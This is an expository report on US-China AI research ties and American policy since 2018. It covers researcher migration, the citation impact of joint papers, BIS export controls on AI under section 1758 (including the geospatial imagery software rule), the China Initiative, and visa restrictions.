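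*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) uses a database of 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021 to track scientists moving between countries. It counts a move when someone who has published from one country begins to publish from another. China was the largest source of AI scientists moving to the United States, and the United States was the largest source of those moving to China. The scientists who went to China had more experience, papers and citations than those who went to the United States. The method exaggerates how unfavorable this exchange looks for the United States, because it misses people who move before they publish. If a student leaves Beijing at 22 without having published and goes home ten years later as a professor, only her return is counted.

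The scientists who moved kept working with colleagues in the country they had left. Those who had moved to China collaborated with US-based co-authors at a rate of 54 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for scientists in China with similar careers who had not come from America. Those who had moved to the United States collaborated with co-authors in China at a rate of 42 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for their counterparts. Over the ten years after a move, the rate fell from 57 to about 36 per cent among those who had moved to China and rose from 45 to 51 per cent among those who had moved to the United States.

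### Laboratories in both countries

The best-known corporate channel is Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. Bill Gates set it up in 1998, and its first head was Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). In 2015 four researchers there designed ResNet, an image-recognition network. Networks with very many layers had been hard to train, but in ResNet each block of layers learns only a correction, which the network adds to the block's input. This made networks of more than a hundred layers practical, and today's language models use the same technique.

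An opinion piece in The Stanford Review credits this laboratory with most of the important Chinese AI papers of those years and treats it as an American company's outpost. Microsoft did own the laboratory and pay for the research, but anyone could read the results, and the researchers went on to work in both countries. Kaiming He, ResNet's first author, moved to Facebook's laboratory in California and later to MIT. Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang joined Megvii, a face-recognition company in Beijing, and Shaoqing Ren went to work on self-driving cars in China.

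Chinese companies also went to America to find talent. According to Kania's China Brief essay *Technological Entanglement?*, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime were all setting up laboratories or research partnerships in the United States by late 2017, when Google opened an AI laboratory in China. *China's Threat to American Government and Private Sector Research and Innovation Leadership*, Kania's later testimony to Congress (2018), also describes partnerships with universities. MIT's computer science laboratory began a five-year collaboration with iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, in June 2017, and Huawei put $1 million into AI research at Berkeley the same year.

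In one of her examples, the US government forbade Nvidia and Intel in April 2015 to sell processors to four Chinese supercomputer centres. Two months later Nvidia formed a partnership with the Chinese computer maker Sugon and a state research institute. The partnership included joint laboratories for deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and the ban does not appear to have affected it.

### Papers, code and conferences

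American and Chinese researchers co-wrote fewer than 1,000 AI papers a year before 2010, according to AlShebli and colleagues, and the number rose through the following decade. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest research partner of American scientists across all fields. According to a US National Science Foundation report cited by Laurenceson (2018), 23 per cent of American science and engineering articles with a foreign co-author had one from China.

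That share covers only international papers, and most papers are not international. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines about 713,000 AI papers from 2000 to 2019. Of those with at least one author in China, more than 70 per cent had no foreign author, and less than 12 per cent had an American one. Joint US-Chinese papers are also a small share of those at the top conference, NeurIPS. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* reports 141 out of 5,290 in 2025.

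Joint papers are therefore only the most visible tie between US and Chinese research. A student in Wuhan could learn just as much from an American paper with no Chinese co-author, especially once researchers began posting their code on GitHub, a website for sharing software. Google released TensorFlow, its toolkit for building neural networks, in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch soon afterwards. Researchers in both countries adopted these tools, so one group could be running another's method within days of its publication.

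Min and colleagues tried to measure how fast China caught up. For each year, they took the keywords of all-American papers and looked for the year in which the keywords of all-Chinese papers resembled them most. The delay averaged 5.6 years for American papers from 2000 to 2009, then fell to five years for papers from 2010, one year for papers from 2015, and zero for papers from 2018. Because the data end in 2019, the search could have found a delay of up to four years for papers from 2015, but only up to one year for papers from 2018. The 2015 figure is therefore better evidence. Keywords measure what researchers work on, not how well they do it, and China was still behind on quality as measured by citations and acceptance at the best conferences.

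### The dual-use dilemma

Kania was concerned about what happens to civilian research once a Chinese partner has it. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China's government expects universities and private companies to share their advances with the armed forces. A commission under Xi Jinping has overseen the policy since early 2017, and the national AI plan of July 2017 explicitly adopts it. Several of the partners in Kania's testimony also worked with the Chinese military or police. Sugon worked on military command systems. The Central Military Commission funded some of Tsinghua University's research while the university was planning to cooperate with Google. iFlytek's technology helped the Chinese police build a collection of voice recordings for identifying people.

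She called this a dual-use dilemma. Openness makes science productive, but it also lets the Chinese state take results for purposes that a foreign partner never learns about. An American scientist can follow every rule and still contribute to a weapon, because nothing in the project shows how others will use the results. This is a problem for any export control that depends on knowing the end user.

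Kania had less evidence of how often this happens. Her most striking case was Liu Ruopeng, a Duke University doctoral student who allegedly took research funded by the US military and went on to found an institute in China that supports the Chinese military. The research was on metamaterials, not AI, and she described the case as extreme. She knew of at least two doctoral students from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology at American universities in autumn 2017, when American campuses had a great many Chinese students. So she opposed restrictions based on nationality alone. She wanted stricter visa checks for people with direct ties to foreign militaries, governments or intelligence services, and a review of partnerships involving foreign state money. She also suggested a faster route to citizenship for talented researchers.

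Others thought openness benefited China more, whatever the safeguards. CSET (2019) concluded that China was effectively supplementing its own research with foreign models and would probably continue, and that evidence did not support the belief that democracies have a creative advantage. If that is right, the United States cannot count on faster discovery to keep it ahead, as the Corson panel had hoped it would. The openness was also uneven, since Baidu planned to test self-driving cars in the United States when American companies could not test theirs in China.

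In *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”*, Bateman (2022) divides the American debate into three camps. Restrictionists think technology ties are zero-sum and favour Beijing. Cooperationists think America gains from most of these ties. Centrists, including Bateman, see mixed effects and want narrow restrictions alongside large investments at home. The camps disagree partly about values or risk and partly about facts, such as whether people trained in America stay there.

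### Where leading researchers trained and where they work

The usual evidence on AI researchers' origins comes from papers at the NeurIPS conference. For 2019, the Paulson Institute drew a random sample of 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers and looked up all 675 authors on personal websites and LinkedIn. It used the country of each author's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) describes the method and the results for 2019 and 2022. The newest figures, in The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race*, cover 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors from the 2025 conference. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* is the source for one of the 2022 figures.

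| NeurIPS conference | Authors with a first degree from China | The same share among authors at US institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 27% |
| 2022 | Nearly half | 38% |
| 2025 | 51% | About 35% |

Over the same six years, the share of authors with an American first degree fell from about 20 to 12 per cent. Between 2019 and 2022, the share working at US institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent, and the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent.

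Between 2019 and 2022, US institutions came to depend more on Chinese talent while attracting a smaller share of it. In 2019, 56 per cent of the authors with Chinese first degrees were at US institutions. In 2022, 42 per cent of all authors were at US institutions, and 38 per cent of that group had Chinese first degrees. They made up 16 per cent of all authors, but only about a third of those with Chinese first degrees. US institutions also relied less on people with first degrees from other countries. According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, people with American or Chinese first degrees made up 75 per cent of the leading researchers at US institutions in 2022, up from 58 per cent in 2019.

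These samples have weaknesses. Co-authors often share a laboratory, so a sample of 675 authors is less informative than 675 people drawn separately. The conference also accepted almost four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so an accepted author in 2025 may be less exceptional than one in 2019. And the companies with the strongest models now publish little of their best work. The available information about their staff suggests a similar dependence, though the degree varies. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that seven of the 11 researchers whom Mark Zuckerberg named for Meta's Superintelligence Lab were born in China. The Economist found that 15 per cent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, a list that includes marketing and design staff, had a degree from a Chinese institution.

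The restrictionists' best evidence on whether researchers stay in the United States or leave comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models surprised American investors in January 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that a 2025 study from the Hoover Institution at Stanford described a "one-way knowledge transfer" in China's favour, because most of the DeepSeek researchers who had trained in America had gone home. Hoover's June 2026 update covers 356 authors. Eighty had worked or studied in the United States, and they were the most cited group. Of the 271 whose careers could be traced, 53.5 per cent had never worked or studied outside China.

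The first of those findings is weak evidence of how often researchers return, because a study of people who work for a Chinese company will mostly miss those who stayed in America. Sheehan and Zhuang instead tracked 100 Chinese researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at US institutions in 2025. Their sample leaves out anyone who had gone home before 2019. The two results can both be true, but only Sheehan and Zhuang's measures how often researchers return. The DeepSeek data are stronger evidence that China no longer needs American universities to produce researchers at the frontier, and visa rules and deemed export licences do not affect researchers who never leave China.

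### What joint papers are worth

The case for protecting joint research depends partly on whether it is better than what each country would do alone. Nobody can observe that directly, so most studies count citations. Min and colleagues give these figures for AI articles from 2017 to 2021, with a citation impact of 1.0 as the world average.

| Articles with authors from | Number | Citation impact | Share in the world's most-cited 1% |
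|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, without China | 67,988 | 2.5 | 4.9% |
| China, without the United States | 107,112 | 1.6 | 3.3% |
| Both | 28,428 | 2.7 | 6.1% |

On these figures, joint papers were cited about 70 per cent more than purely Chinese papers and about 8 per cent more than purely American ones. The comparison is crude because joint papers have more authors, and therefore more colleagues who might cite the work. They may also appear in better journals or come from richer universities.

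Matching can remove such differences. Min and colleagues compared each of 3,229 joint AI papers with papers by authors from only one of the two countries. The matched papers had the same number of authors and appeared in the same year, at the same conference or in the same journal. If a five-author joint paper at NeurIPS 2017 had three all-Chinese matches, each match would count for one-third, so together they would weigh as much as the joint paper. The joint papers still did better than both the all-Chinese and the all-American papers.

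AlShebli and colleagues compared citations between papers matched on year, team size and the institution of the last author, who in this field usually heads the laboratory. They counted a paper as American or Chinese by where that person worked. Chinese-led papers with an American co-author received more citations than their matches throughout 2000–2021. For American-led papers, a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade, and a clear advantage appeared only in the last five years. The advantage was larger in AI than in any of the seven other areas of computer science they checked.

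Matching only equalises what the database records, and it does not record talent. If one of two professors at the same Beijing university has a co-author at Stanford, she may have him because she was already the better scientist, and her papers would have done well without him. AlShebli and colleagues partly addressed this objection by comparing joint and purely national papers by the same last author, and the advantage remained. Better laboratory heads therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but a professor may still save her best idea for the Stanford project, or the co-author may be a star who would have attracted the citations anywhere. To separate these explanations, researchers would need something that changed who could collaborate for reasons unrelated to ability.

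Citations can also rise because more people hear about a paper. AlShebli and colleagues tested for this by excluding citations from the leading author's own country, but for an American-led paper that still leaves citations from China, where a Chinese co-author is best known. The American advantage appeared while China's output of AI papers was growing fast, so part of it may come from a larger Chinese readership. Joint papers also got into the top five AI conferences more often, where reviewers do not see authors' names. That result is harder to explain by publicity, though the comparison did not use matching.

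The available data suggest that China gained more per joint paper and gained earlier. It also gained training for its students and a few returnees who now lead companies, such as Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded the AI company Moonshot. America gained people, most of whom stayed, and later some citations. An exploratory comparison by AlShebli and colleagues suggests that America might now lose more than China if the two stopped collaborating. American-led papers had the most impact when the partner was China, while Chinese-led papers had more impact with partners in five other countries, including Britain and South Korea, than with American partners. CSET calculated that, across all fields of science from 2010 to 2019, China's partners would lose a larger share of their output than China would if their joint papers were removed.

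None of this will persuade a restrictionist. A joint paper that helps both countries equally still narrows the leader's lead, which someone who cares mainly about relative military power will count as a loss. A cooperationist can answer that ending joint papers would not have stopped researchers in China from reading American ones, and that most of the growth in Chinese AI research came from papers without any foreign author.

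## The 2018 law on emerging technology and the dispute over AI algorithms

In section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, passed in August 2018, Congress told the government to find and control new technologies that the export rules had missed. At the time, American and Chinese AI researchers were publishing at the same conferences and building on the same code. The section began as an argument about investment. Bills introduced in late 2017 would have given new powers to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investment in American businesses, including the power to review American companies' investments abroad if these might give foreigners uncontrolled technology. Congress wrote section 1758 to address concerns about that proposal, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export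 Controls*.

### What Congress told officials to weigh

The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as 50 USC 4817, concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing lists do not already cover. Congress defined neither word. BIS seems to have understood emerging technologies as those still in development, and foundational ones as mature and already in production. Several departments, including Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, must search for both kinds together, using public and classified information. They must take three things into account:

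- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- what export controls might do to its development in the United States;
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

These tests have no pass mark. Officials have to consider them, but could legally control a technology that several other countries already make.

Officials have less freedom once they have identified a technology. Commerce must then require a licence at least for exports to countries under a US embargo, which includes China because it is under an arms embargo. Commerce may write exceptions, such as for finished products that a company sells to customers generally or for contributions to industry standards. The State Department must propose the same control to the relevant international group of exporting countries. If the group has not adopted it after three years, American officials decide whether national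 security justifies keeping the US control without the group.

### The notice and the 245 comments

The public part of the work began on 19 November 2018, when BIS published *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), a notice that listed 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. Under AI it gave eleven examples: neural networks and deep learning, genetic algorithms, reinforcement learning, computer vision, expert systems, speech processing, natural language processing, planning, audio and video manipulation, AI cloud technologies, and AI chipsets. The examples are a mix of methods, tasks and products. Read literally, the list covered nearly the whole field, including expert systems, which apply rules that people have written down and were popular in the 1980s.

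Before proposing any controls, BIS asked for help identifying specific technologies within the categories. It also asked how to define "emerging", how far other countries had developed these technologies, and how controls would affect American leadership. It said it did not seek to extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research. After requests for more time, BIS moved the comment deadline from 19 December 2018 to 10 January 2019. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, count 245 comments by the new deadline.

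The comments came from companies, industry associations, advocacy groups and universities. Debevoise's *What Is On The Horizon For Export Controls on “Emerging Technologies”?* (2019) reports that the main respondents broadly agreed that controls should be precise, aimed at particular uses and users, and adopted with allies. They also said neural networks, computer vision and language processing were already in wide commercial use, and that the United States was only one of several leading countries. R Street Institute's *Comments to U.S. Department of Commerce* described free American software such as TensorFlow as a national advantage that controls might endanger.

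Most respondents stood to lose from new controls, and their advice would have left little for BIS to control. They asked it not to control any technology already in wide use, and some also asked it to wait until a technology had a viable proof of concept. In AI, a technology can go from proof of concept to wide use in a few months, because researchers publish their methods and other people build products with them.

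Matheny (2019), writing as director of CSET, argued that nobody can draw up a practical list of the principles, algorithms, weights and datasets that make up AI, a problem that does not depend on anyone's commercial interest. A vague rule would slow down the conscientious researchers the government has least reason to worry about, because they would share less than the law allows. Brazen researchers would exploit the vagueness to avoid complying.

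### Computer vision as a test case

Computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises what is in an image, was one of the eleven examples. Suppose BIS had required a licence to send any unpublished computer vision technology or source code to China.

The control would have come too late to prevent development abroad. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing had designed ResNet three years before the notice. In *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage* (2018), Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations and Samm Sacks of the Center for Strategic and International Studies named computer vision among the fields in which Chinese start-ups excelled.

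The controls would have considerably affected American research. Leung and colleagues state that foreign nationals made up more than half of the top AI talent working in the United States, with the largest group coming from China. University research intended for publication would have stayed exempt, but companies that make products such as self-driving cars and medical scanners would have needed licences to share their work with many of their Chinese employees.

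The control would not have been very effective either. A Chinese company would still have had the published network designs, the free software and its own data. It would have lost only whatever advantage the best unpublished American method had over the best published one. Where companies publish quickly, that advantage is small and does not last.

A narrow control is more likely to succeed. For example, it could cover software that finds camouflaged missile launchers in radar images. Few civilian customers would want this software, and its maker would have strong reasons to keep it secret. BIS would still need evidence that foreign suppliers could not match it, and a technical threshold that separates it from software for finding lost ships.

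In the Council on Governmental Relations' *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), five university and medical school associations proposed a similar definition. A technology would count as emerging only if it were required for a specific and identifiable weapon, intelligence or terrorist application and gave the United States an identifiable advantage. The associations also warned that a control fails if exporters need to know military secrets to tell whether it applies to them. This is a problem for the imagined entry, since the performance that matters against camouflage is probably classified.

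The associations' definition would also have excluded anything that foreign countries were already developing. They called their standards a distillation of the law, but Congress had only asked officials to take foreign development into account. Under the associations' definition, even a weak foreign imitation would have ruled out a control.

### What the critics preferred

Leung and colleagues argue that an export control can force a rival to develop a technology instead of buying it, but only if the countries imposing the control dominate the market and can physically stop the product. They found that the United States had a clear monopoly on few components of AI. Algorithms can be sent over any internet connection, as encryption software was, and much of the most valuable know-how is in people's heads rather than in files. A government that wants to keep that know-how will be tempted to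 restrict people and their conversations, but if this drives foreign experts away, they will take their skills to its competitors.

Leung and colleagues add that controls reduce companies' sales, which pay for research. Their main example is the American satellite industry's loss of market share in the late 1990s. This is weak evidence because most of their figures predate the stricter rules. Their argument about people is stronger. Most Chinese graduates of American AI doctoral programmes were staying in the country, so the United States had a lot to lose by making them unwelcome.

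They therefore wanted better science teaching, easier visas and closer work with allies. Skilled workers waited several months for an American visa, compared with about two weeks for a Canadian one. They also thought that cooperation with China on AI safety and technical standards might be necessary. They thought export controls could plausibly work only on the equipment and expertise for designing and making AI chips, where a few democracies had an edge.

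Laskai and Sacks had a different reason for caution, which was that American companies also gained knowledge and income in China. The American chip company Xilinx had just bought DeePhi, a respected Beijing start-up that worked on running neural networks efficiently. Qualcomm and Intel made large profits in China and spent much of them on research. Laskai and Sacks still wanted some defences, and borrowed former defence secretary Robert Gates's phrase "small yard, high fence" to describe protecting a few technologies very strictly. Officials would choose these by asking which matter most to national security and where China is furthest behind, and so most likely to steal.

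They preferred screening Chinese investment to other tools, and wanted it used "as a scalpel". They advised officials to look at who owns a company, how it is governed and whether it has large contracts with the Chinese military. A Communist Party office on the premises proves little, because private companies need one to do business.

The most detailed proposal, CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020), separates general-purpose AI software from software built for one application. Flynn compares the general-purpose software, such as the free libraries, to a machine shop where anyone can make specialised tools. Companies give this software away because outside programmers improve it, new employees arrive already knowing it, and it helps to sell other products. An export control would have to work against the wishes of the owners, who want the software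 to spread.

Software for a single application is expensive to build, and a company such as Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, charges thousands of dollars per user and guards its product. Flynn thought officials could control such software, along with trained algorithms and militarily sensitive data, but he believed existing rules covered most of it. Where they fell short, he wanted controls on particular users and on uses such as censorship and surveillance. He expected many AI researchers to support these controls because they disliked state oppression.

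His first priority was the equipment that makes chips. Only one company made the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It produced a few dozen a year, at $116 million each. Flynn and Matheny both advised against controlling AI chips before controlling that equipment. After the US government stopped Intel from supplying Chinese supercomputer centres, China used its own processors to build the Sunway TaihuLight, which was the world's fastest computer for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and the Chinese chip industry gained about as much, along with experience.

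Flynn's division between general and specific software no longer works well. He assumed that a trained system "can only serve a single, narrow purpose", which was a fair description of most image classifiers. A large language model is also a trained system, but it can translate, write code and answer questions about chemistry. It is general by Flynn's division, yet its owner may have spent heavily on it and may guard it as closely as Palantir guards its software. Flynn's case against controls on free libraries therefore does not settle how to treat such a model. He notes that OpenAI, then a non-profit, withheld one of its trained models in 2019 for fear of misuse, which was an early sign of this change. He cites other researchers' protests as a reason for the government not to interfere with sharing.

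### The case for restriction

Controls on users and uses face the dual-use dilemma that Elsa Kania described, because a civilian customer in China can pass technology on to the military. Laskai and Sacks accept that China's policy of military-civil fusion is a good reason to screen Chinese investment. If exporters cannot find out where a technology will end up, the government can only restrict its export to all of China or accept that it may reach the military.

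Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *China Technology Transfer Control Act of 2019* in May of that year. The bill would have had Congress declare that China exploits lawful transfers, as well as theft, to support its military. Within 180 days of enactment, the president would have had to control exports to China of all "covered" technology and intellectual property. This included anything that would contribute significantly to China's military potential to the detriment of American security, and technology that China's government used to violate human rights. It also included technology used to make products on a new list, which had to cover AI, robotics and semiconductors, as well as farm machinery and railway equipment. Foreigners who knowingly sold covered technology to China would have faced sanctions, as would Chinese users who knowingly received it illegally.

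The bill had none of the three tests from the 2018 law, so officials would not have had to consider whether China could get the same thing elsewhere. Its definition of intellectual property included every copyrighted work, and it had no exemption for published research, although the president might have added one in the regulations. *Sen. Hawley Introduces Bill to Stop the Chinese Military’s Acquisition*, from Sen. Hawley's office, gives the example of a Chinese state-controlled entity that used a loophole to rent bandwidth on American satellites it could not legally have bought. This example supports closing a gap in the satellite rules but is hardly evidence about algorithms. According to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*, the bill had three sponsors, all Republicans, and died in the Senate Banking Committee. A House Republican introduced another bill under the same name, the U.S. House of Representatives'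 *China Technology Transfer Control Act of 2025* (2025).

Despite the bill's faults, there is a more modest case for restriction. The critics' best evidence concerned published algorithms, which nobody can withdraw, but a company's secret training methods are not available abroad until someone leaks, sells or rediscovers them. A licence requirement would also let officials approve harmless transfers while delaying a few that matter. Leung and colleagues agree that the skills of experienced researchers are valuable and hard to copy. They object to controlling those skills mainly because it would sacrifice talent and openness, but someone who thinks delaying a Chinese weapon by a few years matters more would disagree. Neither side had a measurement of how long controls would delay such a weapon.

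### The control on satellite-image software

On 6 January 2020 BIS imposed its first control on a kind of AI software. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covers programs for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used on images, to analyse geospatial images and point clouds. A point cloud is a set of measured points that together form a digital model of a surface. The program had to do all four of these things:

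1. Give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects such as vehicles or houses, so as to collect examples of what to look for and of what to ignore.
2. Adjust the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples so that they vary less.
3. Train the network on both sets of examples.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in images, by matching its rotational pattern with that of the positive examples.

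An analyst looking for a certain type of truck might mark two hundred examples in old satellite pictures, along with some sheds that look similar from above. The trucks point in different directions, so the program rotates them to a common orientation before it trains the network. The network can then search thousands of new pictures for the same type of truck. An army could use this to follow missile launchers, or an insurer to count damaged roofs.

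For the first time, as Bown (2020) notes, American companies needed a special licence to sell satellite imagery software abroad. The requirement applied to every country except Canada. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) warned that, under the deemed export rule, an employer needed a licence even to show the source code to the foreign engineer on a work visa who had written it. The control did not cover technology, however, so the engineer could explain the method in an email to a colleague abroad.

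The four conditions made the control narrow. According to the law firm WSGR, a program that lacked one of them was probably exempt, but separate programs that met all four when combined were probably covered. The law firm Paul Hastings said that general AI software able to do the same job was covered only if someone had developed it for that purpose. Because a graphical interface was one of the conditions, a company could have avoided the control by replacing it with typed commands.

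Parts of the wording were still unclear. The EAR do not define "geospatial", and Akin Gump's lawyers asked whether it covered the laser scanners on self-driving cars or a panoramic video from a phone. They also asked whether matching "rotational patterns" was a common feature of image recognition. BIS did not say which security problem made the control urgent. Officials usually find candidates for this kind of temporary control when a company asks how to classify a product and no existing entry fits. The oddly specific conditions suggest that something similar happened here, though BIS named no product.

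BIS had put the software in the temporary 0Y521 series, where a classification lasts one year unless BIS extends it. Akin Gump's lawyers said that this was not a section 1758 control as such. They suspected that BIS wanted to act immediately, without first publishing a proposal and taking comments as section 1758 would have required. Two years later, BIS described the software as an "emerging technology" and the control as consistent with section 1758. The choice mattered little, because either way the United States had to seek agreement from other countries and reconsider the control after three years.

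The United States took the proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that succeeded CoCom. According to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2021 it had too little time to discuss the proposal. BIS extended the control each January, the second time until 6 January 2023, and planned to try again at the group's 2022 plenary, as Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported. Extending the control beyond three years would have required the head of BIS to find that an extension was in the national interest and publish the decision.

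The control then appears to have lapsed. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a table last updated in January 2025, still gives 6 January 2023 as the date the software becomes EAR99, a classification that seldom requires a licence. The table shows no later amendment. Entries can remain in it after a control ends, as with an epoxy whose classification expired in 2016.

### Why little else followed

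The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised Commerce for failing to carry out the 2018 law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. Commerce had collected comments on emerging technologies and then, in August 2020, on foundational ones, but had not drawn up the lists that Congress wanted.

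For AI algorithms, the obstacles were probably those the comments had described. A broad entry would have done badly on all three tests, and developers could easily design around a precise one. The geospatial control also showed that a narrow entry could achieve little without other countries, since it restricted only American sellers while BIS waited for others to join. Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so agreement became even less likely after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

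The law covers foundational as well as emerging technologies, so it could cover AI even if, as many respondents had argued, AI was too mature to count as emerging. BIS's *Emerging Technologies* explains that the bureau now avoids this argument by calling both kinds "1758 technologies". BIS is still looking for technologies that qualify. Its *Emerging Technology Division* describes an office that assesses how mature a technology is, whether the United States leads in it and whether foreigners can get it elsewhere. Officials turned to section 1758 again in 2026.

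Officials could also act without defining an algorithm. WTTL's *Catch-All Rules as Solution to AI Export Controls* reports a proposal by Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, who had also suggested a successor to CoCom, for BIS to apply its existing "catch-all" rules to large language models such as GPT-4. Because these rules depend on the user and the use, BIS could require a licence for an unlisted model when someone meant to use it for weapons development or on the battlefield. This approach avoids the definition problem Matheny described, but not the dual-use dilemma.

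## Prosecutions, visa limits and conference rules: effects on research since 2018

While BIS was trying to decide which algorithms to control, other parts of the US government were restricting researchers. Prosecutors, visa officers and grant agencies could act on where a scientist had worked or who had paid her, without having to define AI or find an entry on the control list. They could do this even if all her work was fundamental research exempt from the export rules. Because these measures applied to science as a whole, most studies of their effects cover many fields, and only some of the evidence is about AI.

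### The China Initiative

In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) report in *Scientific Isolation?* that only a small share of its cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which punishes the theft of trade secrets. Many cases instead concerned "research integrity". Applicants for federal grants must list their other posts and funding so that the agency can spot conflicts of interest and avoid paying twice for the same work. A scientist who left out a Chinese appointment could face charges of fraud or making false statements, and prosecutors did not have to show that any technology had reached China.

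*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) counts about 150 academic scientists whom the government openly investigated and two dozen whom it charged. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, the first academic to stand trial under the China Initiative. That December a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. Federal agents had arrested Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year after his arrest.

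The department defended the programme with figures from its own caseload, quoted in *Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022). About 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and around 60 per cent of its trade secret cases had some link to China. These figures cover only the cases that prosecutors chose to bring, so they are a poor measure of how much theft occurred, and they have little to do with failures to disclose foreign ties on grant forms. A better defence of the disclosure cases is that an agency cannot judge the risk of a foreign tie it does not know about. But an agency can enforce its rules by withdrawing a grant, which seems a more fitting penalty for a careless omission than a criminal trial.

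Scientists and civil rights groups accused the department of ethnic profiling, and in February 2022 it dropped the Initiative. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under one country's name had helped to create the impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. According to Xie and colleagues, the department dropped only the name and continued the work. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, notes in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* that some members of Congress want to bring the programme back.

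### Visas

In 2018 the State Department began to examine Chinese students and scholars more closely and shortened the visas of some graduate students in fields such as robotics and aviation to one year. On 29 May 2020 President Trump issued a proclamation that barred Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas if they had studied at, worked for or received money from an organisation that "implements or supports" China's policy of military-civil fusion. The bar exempted undergraduates and permanent residents. By September 2020 the department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation, which the Biden administration left in force.

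The proclamation could apply much more widely than the visa checks Elsa Kania had recommended, because military-civil fusion also involves civilian universities and the government published no list of the organisations it covered. An applicant from a large engineering university could not tell in advance whether her first degree would count against her. A visa refusal is also more restrictive than a deemed export licence requirement, because it keeps the student from all of the laboratory's work, including work that anyone may read, and prevents her from contributing her own ideas there.

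Visa policy became less predictable in 2025. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with ties to the Communist Party or studying in critical fields. Within weeks, during trade talks with Beijing, Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for foreign engineers.

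Simon (2026) reports in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019. By 2024–25 it had fallen to about 266,000. The pandemic accounts for some of the decline. Wagner and Cai report that Chinese students received only a tenth as many visas in 2020 as before the pandemic. Simon accepts that limits on access may weaken China, but argues that the American advantage lies in attracting and keeping talent from everywhere, and that the limits make this harder.

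### American scientists with Chinese partners

Most of the careful studies of this period use difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in an outcome among people affected by a policy with the change over the same years among similar people who were not affected. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect, provided that the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the policy.

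Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, applied the method to scientists in the United States. They started with 13,104 scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013, and 52,059 whose foreign co-authors all came from countries other than China. All of them had led or co-led at least one grant. They then matched the two groups on field, career stage, funding, citations and several other traits, measured before the tensions began, which left 6,926 scientists with Chinese partners and 13,685 without.

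They estimated an equation for each scientist *i* in each year *t*:

*Y*ᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁(Treatᵢ × Postₜ) + γ*X*ᵢₜ + scientist effect + year effect + error

*Y* is the logarithm of annual funding, Treat is 1 for scientists with Chinese partners, and Post is 1 from 2019 onwards. The scientist effect controls for fixed differences between scientists, the year effect controls for changes that affected everyone in a given year, and *X* holds traits that change over time, such as the number of papers published. The coefficient of interest, β₁, was −0.193 for federal funding. Since e⁻⁰·¹⁹³ is about 0.825, scientists with Chinese partners received 17.5 per cent less federal money a year than the comparison implies they otherwise would have. For funding from all sources, the reduction was 10.8 per cent, with weaker evidence.

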